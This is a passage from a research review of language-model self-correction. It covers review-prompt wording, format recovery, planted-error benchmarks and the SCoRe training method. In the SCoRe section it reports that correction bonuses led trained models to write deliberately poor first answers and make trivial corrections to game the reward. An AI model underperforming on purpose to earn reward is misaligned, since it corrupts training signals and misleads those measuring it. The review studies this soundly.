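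The researchers ran this test on ten model-task pairs. As a control, they continued 40 readable replies in each pair, expecting the continuation to give the extracted answer again at least 90% of the time. Both ARC pairs failed, at 28% and 43%. When the multiple-choice extractor found no proper answer, it could take any stand-alone letter from the reasoning, so many of the "readable" ARC answers were probably misreadings. The ARC content margins under the first prompts are therefore unreliable.

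The other eight pairs passed this control. In six of them, the continuation recovered at least 80% as many right answers as the full revision, which was the paper's test for a format effect. This test is lenient, and the full revision recovered more than the continuation in five of the eight pairs, by about 4 to 20 points. The gap was largest for the 4B model on CommonsenseQA (about 47% for the full revision against 27% for the continuation) and MMLU (56% against 41%), the two pairs that failed the test. The researchers also adjusted the parser after seeing its failures, and they treat this experiment as exploratory.

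Another experiment made every answer readable. It froze the text of both the first and the revised replies, then used grammar-constrained decoding to add a final answer. For multiple-choice questions, the model could write only an option letter, and for GSM8K only a number. If the original gain came purely from format, it should shrink to the content margin. The share of the gap closed is

1 − |total after forced extraction − content margin| / |original total − content margin|

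The next table shows the six pairs in which at least 8% of the first answers were unreadable. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and task | Unreadable at first | Original total | Content margin | Total after forced extraction | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MMLU | 14.3% | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |
| 2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
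| 4B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| 9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| 4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |

The paper reports a median of 71% and eight pairs that met the 8% cut, two of which closed the gap completely. In its table, only these six pairs are above the cut, and their median is 71%. The two pairs that closed the gap completely were the 2B and 4B models on ARC, which are below the cut because 6.3% and 4.8% of their first answers were unreadable.

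On MMLU, the 4B and 9B models kept gains of about 5 points even when every answer was readable. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The content margin may miss real improvements among the items that were unreadable at first, or the forced ending may itself prompt the model to work out an answer. The token limit may also contribute. If the first reply was cut off partway through its reasoning, the forced letter was partly a guess, and the revised reply had more room to finish. The gain would then be real but come from extra tokens rather than successful review. Letting the first reply continue with the same number of extra tokens would separate the effect of length from that of review.

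### Where the answers did change

Across the 29 pairs in the main experiments, the largest gains were mostly format recovery. The 9B model gained 14.5 points on MMLU, 13.8 of them from recovery, and 10.3 points on MATH, almost all from recovery. Gemma 4 gained between 0.5 and 4.0 points on three tasks without changing any answer that was readable both times. In the 12 pairs where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, the format margin exceeded the content margin by a median of 5.5 points. Hua and colleagues raised a similar concern about scoring when they compared prompt templates.

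TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short free-text answers, was an exception. The 4B model gained 3.3 points there, 3.0 of them from content. The 9B model's content margin was only +0.7. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as clearly positive at both sizes, with confidence intervals between +1 and +5 points, but +0.7 lies outside that range. The 9B model also gained 2.4 points, or about four problems, on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, and all of that gain came from content.

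The two smallest models often changed answers for the worse. In five of their six pairs, the content margin was between −2.3 and −5.3 points, and the models changed between 7% and 20% of the answers that were readable both times. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1% on the same tasks. On MMLU, the 2B model's recovery of 10.7 points outweighed this harm and hid it in the overall accuracy, which rose by 8 points.

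In a statistical model, the odds of a harmful change were about 21 times higher for the small models. But the comparison has only two models in each group. An exact test that treats each model as one observation can't produce a p-value below one third, so the result isn't strong evidence for a general effect of size.

The paper's title refers to the minimum quality a confidence signal needs before a gate can add at least one point of accuracy. Chen and colleagues measure quality as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. The best signal fell below the minimum for all six pairs of small model and benchmark. It scored 0.739 against a minimum of 0.764 for the 2B model on GSM8K, and 0.646 against 0.836 for the 0.8B model on ARC.

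The larger models, by contrast, changed too few answers for a gate to help. Even a perfect choice of which answers to revise would have added at most 3.6 points to the better of always revising and never revising. For the most promising pair of model and dataset, the 9B model on TriviaQA, a gate added only 0.5 points on held-out questions and did no better than a random gate that revised equally often.

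### A clash of delimiters and a test of larger models

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 2024 method by Li and colleagues, who prompted the model to keep its answer if it was confident and otherwise to update it. If the two answers differed, they used a third prompt to have the model decide. Li and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 rose from 74.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 81.8% to 81.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5% to 88.2%.

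The method asks for the final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. Chen and colleagues attribute the small losses to this output-side mismatch. The content margins were 0 for the 4B model and +0.5 for the 9B model. These results don't refute the original finding, because OpenAI retired that version of GPT-3.5 in 2024.

A further test used two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Scores rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points across the five pairs of model and task, and every content margin was zero. But 22% to 49% of each pair's first answers were unreadable, and only one pair met the paper's limit of 25%. The largest gain, by Hy3 on MMLU, came from 153 questions, and only about half had readable answers both times. The company providing free access withdrew Hy3 before the researchers could finish.

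Many of the answers were probably unreadable because the replies were long and hit the token limit. The results show that format recovery can make a strong model appear to improve a lot, but they are little evidence of how well such a model could review a complete first answer. The forced-extraction test might have clarified this, but it didn't include these two models.

Similar effects may explain some older results. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and suggested that larger models correct themselves better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 14B model rose from 74.5% to between 86.1% and 88.6%, depending on the review prompt, while the 3B model stayed at about 85%. Oddly, the 14B model started more than 10 points below the 3B model. Unreadable first answers could explain both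 the low start and the large gain, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

### How the review prompt makes a model find fault

In their main experiment, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues tested the wording of the review prompt. They argue that the prompts used by Huang and colleagues, which told the model to "find problems" with its answer, imply that the answer is wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems, it noted that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one.

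The researchers compared three sets of prompts on six datasets, at temperature zero to minimise randomness. The table shows average accuracy. The middle set asked the model whether its answer was correct or incorrect, and the neutral set avoided both words.

| Model | Before revision | "Find problems" | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
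| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

For three of the four models, neutral wording prevented a loss of 6 to 12 points but raised accuracy only about 1 point above the starting score. This is therefore stronger evidence that a suspicious prompt does harm than that a neutral one helps. The small gains may also include answers whose format was repaired.

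Huang and colleagues had tried three wordings themselves, also at temperature zero. After one round, Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0% on GSM8K, down from 62.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored between 74.5% and 81.5% on CommonsenseQA, down from 84.0%. The mildest wording, which simply asked the model to verify its answer and explain, lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score the least. But it lowered the model's CommonsenseQA score from 64.0% to 24.0%, so its effect also depends on the task.

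*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that review prompts can make models waver even on simple factual questions. Repeating the question reduced the wavering, which fits the idea that the model responds to the latest instruction at the expense of the original task.

The range can be much wider. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tried nine review prompts on GSM8K in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*. GPT-4o mini's accuracy started at 92.0% and ended between 50.5% and 91.6%, depending on the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash started at 93.1% and ended between 2.5% and 92.7%. A model seems unlikely to change nearly all of its right answers to wrong ones, so many of the final replies in the worst case probably contained no readable answer.

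The best wording also differed between models. On medical exam questions, asking the model to reflect critically on its answer raised GPT-4o mini's score from 62.1% to 63.7% but lowered Gemini's from 55.6% to 43.4%. Asking GPT-4o mini to check whether its answer was wrong lowered its score to 52.5%.

On GSM8K, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues found that prompts that led to more changes to wrong answers also led to more changes to right ones. Some of these changes may only be a loss of the expected answer format, but the pattern suggests that wording affects how readily a model changes its answer more than how well it recognises a mistake. Such a prompt raises both TPR and FPR in the net-gain formula. If the two rates are equal and the starting accuracy is 92%, revision helps only when the model is more than 11.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

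## Errors planted in the model's own answer

A model can correct itself partway through an answer, as well as when a review prompt follows the finished answer. Researchers test correction partway through by planting a mistake in the answer and letting the model continue. They change the content, such as a number, but not the format, so these tests don't measure prompt mismatch itself. One test is still relevant here because it changes only the role the mistake appears under, which has a large effect on accuracy.

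### The same mistake under two roles

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents each test item in two versions that contain the same words and differ only in the position of the markers between the user's turn and the assistant's turn. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. In the internal version, the question is in the user's turn and "The answer is 3." is in the assistant's turn, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without correcting the error. In the external version, the user's turn contains both the question and the wrong answer. The model starts a new reply, and in the example it explained that the answer is 2.

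A model that gets the external version right can evidently work out the answer. Tsui therefore attributes failure on the internal version to the model not using what it knows. The measure of this failure is

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's turn) / P(right | error in the user's turn)

Each probability is the share of items on which the model ends with the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally often from errors in both places, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn.

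The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or reversed. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder problems with mistakes made by a language model. The table shows average accuracy for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error.

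| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. A language model judged the answers, so a strict extractor can't explain the gap. The models varied widely. With the error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout got 97.6% of the trivial questions right, while Qwen3-32B got 0.4%, or one of 286. Most closed models couldn't be tested because their interfaces don't let a tester write the start of a reply. Two exceptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

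The role label may not be the whole cause. A model starting a fresh reply can solve the question again without examining the planted answer, whereas "The answer is 3." is a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that role and position in the conversation always change together in this design. He therefore limits the paper's claims to conversational role and makes none about whether a model recognises its own writing.

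### Adding "Wait"

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The next table compares six of the models with related reasoning models. The reasoning models had the same errors planted in their own answers, but without "Wait" added. The figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Error in the model's turn | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
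| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Each Qwen3 reasoning model has the same weights as its non-reasoning counterpart, and the chat template turns thinking mode on or off. Qwen3-14B's rise from 11.7% to 84.3% therefore came from a change in the template and the longer reasoning it triggers.

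"Wait" keeps the model from ending its turn and implies that something is wrong. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to 61.1% and 60.2%, so the gain depends on the choice of word as well as the chance to continue.

These results don't show that a pipeline should add "Wait" to every answer. Every planted answer in the benchmark is wrong, so adding the word can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the net-gain formula for revision, acc₀ is zero and the second term disappears. On ordinary questions, a model that is right 90% of the time would need to keep nearly all of its right answers for "Wait" to raise its accuracy. The review prompts that lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy hinted at a mistake, as "Wait" does.

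### Training data and the role direction

Tsui's explanation starts with the examples used to train chat models, which people and models write as polished answers that rarely include a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several datasets. In four common sets of chat examples, the median example had none. In two sets of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning examples are also much longer, which must account for part of the difference.

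A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76%. With the error in its own turn, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC and from 13.6% to 61.9% on SCLI5. However, the blind spot is a ratio that compares this accuracy with the model's accuracy when the error is in the user's turn, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 79.7% to 67.8% on SCLI5. Some of the reduction in the blind spot on these two datasets therefore comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors.

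Tsui also looked for the effect of the role inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each planted error in both versions and averaged the difference:

role direction = average of (activations with the error in the model's turn − activations with the error in the user's turn)

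Tsui then steered the models by subtracting this direction at one layer while they processed an error in their own turn. If the direction represents the role, this should make the model treat its own text more like the user's. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 31.4% at the highest strength, about halfway to the 65.2% it scored with the error in the user's turn. Steering with a random direction of the same size gave only 2.8%. The direction came from GSM8K-SC, but subtracting it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two datasets.

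At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message. This suggests the direction carries information about whose turn it is, and perhaps about when a new reply should begin. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

The results show that a model can know enough to correct an error and still not do so, and that the template's markers affect whether it does. The question and the planted words stay fixed, but p(answer | question, template, history) changes with the role assigned to those words. Steering closed only part of the gap, and the experiment covered just two small models, so the results don't establish that the role label alone decides whether a model corrects itself.

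### Recovery from an altered start

Silver and colleagues tested seven models on unfinished solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B then altered a number, an operator or a key phrase. The tested model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. In a second test, Llama 3.1 405B also wrote the start, so that all seven models continued from the same text.

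The table shows each model's accuracy after the alteration as a percentage of its ordinary accuracy, so 100% would mean the alteration did not lower accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K, own start | GSM8K, common start | MATH-500, own start | MATH-500, common start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 12% | 10% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemo 12B | 11% | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13% | 18% | 44% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 70% | 25% | 72% | 59% |
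| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 48% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 41% | 63% | 63% |
| R1 | 93% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Silver and colleagues conclude that models without special training in long reasoning can correct themselves more often than earlier work implied. That is true of the two 70-billion-parameter models, but the three smallest kept less than a fifth of their accuracy on GSM8K. Many of the planted starts break off mid-sentence, where a model would have to keep writing, so stopping too early can't explain every failure to correct a planted error.

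The models recovered better on MATH-500, although its problems are harder, possibly because 100 tokens are a smaller part of a long solution and leave more room to recover. Some alterations may also have made no difference to the final answer, and this test would count those as recoveries.

QwQ, a reasoning model, is the most relevant case for prompt mismatch. On GSM8K, it got 66.4% right from its own altered starts and 24.0% from the common ones. In one problem, a file downloads at 2 GB a minute, but the common start gave the speed as 5 GB a minute. QwQ used the wrong speed and answered 76 minutes instead of 160. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to begin its usual self-checking when the start was in an unfamiliar style. R1, the other reasoning model, didn't have this problem, so it isn't a general feature of reasoning models.

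The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" in this study refer to whether the tested model wrote the start of the answer. Llama 3.1 405B introduced the error in both cases, so neither test measures how models respond to their own mistakes.

### Bypass, correction and propagation

A right final answer doesn't show that the model noticed the error. In another of Silver and colleagues' problems, the altered start said that a carton holds 20 servings of ice cream instead of 15. Nemo 12B went on to divide by 15 without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, count such cases separately. They sort continuations into three outcomes:

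- In a bypass, the model ignores the altered step and reaches the right answer.
- In a correction, it points out the error and reaches the right answer.
- In a propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

Jia and Mu began with 7,691 questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On maths problems they changed a number or an operator. On other questions they rewrote the step, for example to assert a wrong answer confidently or rule out the right one. This produced 21,238 continuations that they could label.

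| Dataset | Accuracy before alteration | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All continuations | 67.5% | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The overall correction rate of 26.9% depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that judged the outcomes. Jia and Mu had the 15,336 continuations with correct answers judged again under four versions of the judging prompt, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. If the rest count as corrections, the correction rate among all continuations could be from about 8% to 69%.

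Human labels support the lower end of that range. Two annotators labelled 500 continuations, a sample weighted towards disputed cases. Of the 119 that the study had labelled as corrections, they labelled 86 as bypasses. The main judging prompt included an instruction to count a silent return to the right value as a correction, which probably explains most of these disagreements. The strictest definition of correction matched the human labels 84% of the time, and the main prompt 63%.

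Propagation is a more reliable category. The annotators agreed with each other on every case of it, and with the study's labels on 96% of the sample. Most of the remaining disagreements came from errors by the answer extractor. In 18 BBH continuations labelled as propagation, the model's answer was right, and in 15 of those the extractor had picked up a stray letter "A". In a small random sample, correcting the labels reduced BBH's propagation rate from 11 in 25 to 6 in 25, so the extraction errors had made the models look more easily misled than they were.

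### Why harder tasks spread the error

Planted errors propagated more often as the tasks became harder for the model. The type of alteration also differed between datasets and could also have explained the increase, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of alteration type and dataset. On GSM8K, text alterations propagated in 6.5% of cases, close to the 3.9% for numerical ones. On a hard arithmetic task from BBH, numerical alterations propagated in 64.5% of cases. In a statistical model of all the results, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation.

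That percentage overstates how consistent the pattern is. On two other BBH tasks that involve computation, numerical alterations propagated in only 16% and 19% of cases. The comparison between MMLU subjects is more convincing because they share the same format and types of alteration. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, though the second figure comes from just 54 continuations.

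Llama 3.1 8B propagated the planted errors more often than Gemma on every dataset and was less accurate to begin with. A small reasoning model distilled from R1 propagated them much less often than Llama, at 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Propagation therefore depends on the model's training as well as the difficulty of the task.

Jia and Mu's GSM8K results are hard to reconcile with those of Silver and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B still reached the right answer in 96% of Jia and Mu's altered solutions, while the larger Gemma 2 27B kept only 13% of its accuracy in Silver and colleagues' study. The alterations themselves are a likelier cause than Jia and Mu's use of questions the model had already answered correctly, because the larger model normally gets 91% of GSM8K questions right. Silver and colleagues asked for changes that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and their sample alteration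 also updated the calculation that depended on the changed phrase. Most of Jia and Mu's changes on GSM8K were swapped operators. If a swap left the step's original result in place, the model could continue from the right number. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the researchers made the error.

### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Critics can object that models don't make mistakes like these. Jia and Mu agree that no model spontaneously writes that the answer is "clearly" the Golgi apparatus when the question is about energy production in cells. Silver and colleagues say that their alterations may be artificially easy to correct. Many of the alterations contradict a number in the question, so the model can find the error by rereading the question, but a model that has chosen the wrong method has no such number to check.

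When Tsui took errors that small models had really made and put them in the user's turn, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. With errors placed there, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC, but from only 9.9% of its own errors in a set of maths problems. The sets differ in difficulty, and the second contains only questions the model had already failed. Still, most of the errors that a model leaves uncorrected seem to be ones it can't fix even when they appear in the user's turn.

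Training studies have found similar results. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on planted Sudoku errors recognised 94% of such errors but only 8% of natural ones.

A model may also process planted text differently because it didn't write it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. They had Llama 3.1 70B read answers from itself and four other models, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without a template. Its entropy was lowest for its own answers in every format, and placing text in the assistant's turn reduced it further. Role and authorship therefore each have an effect, and an error planted in the assistant's turn has the same role as the model's own errors but not the same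 authorship. A model may be less committed to text it didn't write and so abandon it more readily. Tests with planted errors would then overstate self-correction, though G. and Lindsey didn't test correction. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes tell that someone else inserted text into their turn, and that hidden formatting tags affected how often they did.

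Tsui answers the objection by arguing that the benchmark needs planted errors. A model that fails to correct its own natural mistake may lack the knowledge to correct it. Planting an error that the model can correct when it appears elsewhere rules out that explanation. This is a good defence of the claim that the blind spot exists, but, as Tsui acknowledges, 64.5% is not an estimate of how often deployed models miss mistakes they could fix. Tsui claims only that models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the natural errors.

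Jia and Mu defend planted errors because models increasingly receive wrong steps that they didn't write, from tools, retrieved documents, other agents or people who edit their reasoning. But a pipeline usually delivers such text in a user or tool message, and Tsui's results show that the message's role can change how a model responds. The defence therefore works best for pipelines that write into the model's own turn.

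### From wrong content to wrong format

These recovery rates can't be used to estimate how well a model handles prompt mismatch. A model can check "5 GB a minute" against the question, but the question contains nothing that would reveal a dropped or duplicated template marker. The template fault also stays in place for every token that follows, whereas a model can correct a wrong number and continue from the corrected value.

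The effect of the role is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the template. A pipeline that asks for a review can leave the draft in the assistant's turn or paste it into a new user message. Tsui's results suggest that the model will find more of the errors it is able to fix when the draft is in a user message. The model may also question more of its correct answers, which a benchmark made entirely of wrong answers can't measure. Tsui notes that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as outside input.

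A template fault that puts text under the wrong role could have a similar effect by accident. The model may start to dispute its own earlier replies if they appear in the user's message, or accept a user's mistaken claim if it appears in the assistant's turn. None of these studies tested such a fault. The closest result is that QwQ lost accuracy after a start in an unfamiliar style, but in that test the author of the text changed along with its style.

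## Correctors trained on mistakes they no longer make

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two obstacles to training a model to correct itself. The first is distribution shift, in which the model learns to fix the mistakes in its training data, but the training also changes the mistakes it makes. The second is that the model stops revising its answers. The researchers designed a method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to deal with both.

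### Supervised training on corrections

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answer problems from MATH and then revise its answers. They used the results for two kinds of supervised training. STaR kept only the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT paired wrong answers with separately written right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

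The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The review prompt said only that there might be an error. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
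| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT mostly taught the model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. It hardly increased the number of wrong answers that the model fixed. When the training data included right–right examples, in which both the first answer and the revision were right, revision no longer made any wrong answer right or any right answer wrong.

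To check for distribution shift, the researchers tested the Pair-SFT model throughout training on a fixed set of first answers from the original model and on first answers from the model's current version. Correction improved on the fixed answers, even for problems outside the training set, but became substantially worse on the model's own new answers. The paper plots these results without giving the values.

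Kumar and colleagues got comparable results on code when they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Pair-SFT raised the model's success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, whereas the untrained model had gained 3.0. The two tests use different problems as well as different first answers, so distribution shift may not explain the whole difference.

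The problem can be written as a weighted average. If y₁ is the first answer and c(question, y₁) is the probability that the model's revision of it is right, then for a given question

accuracy after revision = Σ over y₁ of p(y₁ | question, template) × c(question, y₁)

Supervised training raises c for the first answers in the training data. If training also changes p, the model may write first answers for which c is still low.

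Training could also produce these curves by removing the easy mistakes, leaving ones that are harder to fix even if they look familiar. That probably isn't the main cause on MATH, where Pair-SFT left first-answer accuracy almost unchanged.

### How the second answer collapses into the first

Reinforcement learning avoids training on outdated mistakes because the model keeps generating new first answers and learns from revising them. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

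This happens because two strategies both earn full reward on a training problem if the final answer is right. A model can write a mediocre first answer and improve it, or write its best answer first and repeat it. The second strategy is easier to learn, but it leaves the model unable to fix a wrong first answer on a new problem.

### SCoRe's two stages

The first stage of SCoRe trains the second answer while holding the first one still. It maximises the average of

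r₂ − β₂ × KL(current first answers, base model's first answers)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β₂ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Because the model can't earn much reward by improving its first answer, it has to learn to improve the second. The first answers still come from the model being trained, so the training data stay up to date.

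The second stage trains both answers, with a much weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The first answer earns r₁, which is again 1 or 0. The second earns

r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

With α set to 10, the reward is 1 + 10 = 11 for correcting a wrong answer, −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, 1 for keeping a right answer, and 0 for staying wrong.

This bonus could encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. If the first answer were credited with both rewards, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn it 11, compared with 2 for two right answers. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer loses a point and gets none of the bonus.

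Later researchers ran into this problem. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a study of models that turn charts into code, a model given a correction bonus learned to write extremely poor first versions. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a model that reasoned correctly, gave a wrong answer and then made a trivial correction. Both studies used the bonus while training the two attempts as a single sequence, so the first attempt may have received credit for the later correction.

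### Gains on MATH and HumanEval

The next table compares SCoRe with the untrained model, Pair-SFT and Self-Refine, a method that only prompts the model to critique and rewrite its answer. The MATH results are for Gemini 1.5 Flash and the HumanEval results for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Benchmark and method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
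| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| MATH, Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

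The paper's headline gains of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval are improvements in how much accuracy changes from the first answer to the second. On MATH, revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Only 1.2 points of that 15.6-point difference come from fixing more wrong answers, and the other 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, most of the improvement comes from fixing more wrong answers.

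Some of the untrained model's losses on MATH may have come from second answers that the checker couldn't read, rather than from wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how many second answers were unreadable, and rewarding correct answers also trains a model to write them in a form the checker accepts. Trained models can also lose points over format. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that SCoRe's rewrites often hit the token limit on easier problems, which lowered its average score.

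Removing the first stage reduced the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Each difference is about ten problems out of 500, which is weak evidence for either component. Training only on single answers gave a higher first-answer score, 61.8%, but revision then lowered it to 59.4%.

SCoRe also used extra computation more effectively when the model revised its answers than when it only sampled new ones. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first answers and half as revisions of them raised it by 10.5 points.

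### A new prompt may bring new first answers

These results suggest a link with prompt mismatch, though this is an inference, not a finding of Kumar and colleagues. The probability of each first answer in the weighted average above depends on the template, so a new template can give the corrector unfamiliar first answers even if nobody has retrained the model. It may also change c, because the review request usually goes through the same template. A corrector trained on complete solutions, for example, might do badly with answers that break off early or contain a copied placeholder.

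None of these studies trained a corrector under one template and then gave it first answers written under another. The closest is SCoRe's code experiment, where the training prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. The model still gained 12.2 points from revision, which suggests that a trained corrector can still improve answers after some change of prompt. But the problems changed as well, and there was no test with matching prompts to show whether the mismatch reduced the gain.

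### Later attempts to train a second look

Other researchers have since confirmed the collapse, but SCoRe's advantage over simpler training has been harder to reproduce. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built their own version of SCoRe because the original code wasn't public. They compared it with ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning and with PAG, in which the model first judges its answer and revises it only if it finds an error. The table shows final accuracy. The last row covers four mathematics benchmarks.

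| Model and test | Untrained | Two-turn training | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 52.4% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | 26.6% | 35.4% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four benchmarks | 32.8% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 38.3% |

Under ordinary two-turn training, the model quickly stopped changing its answers, as in the original study. SCoRe reduced this problem but hardly affected final accuracy. With even less capable models, SCoRe's first stage can fail. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the KL term exploded during training and the reward fell towards zero.

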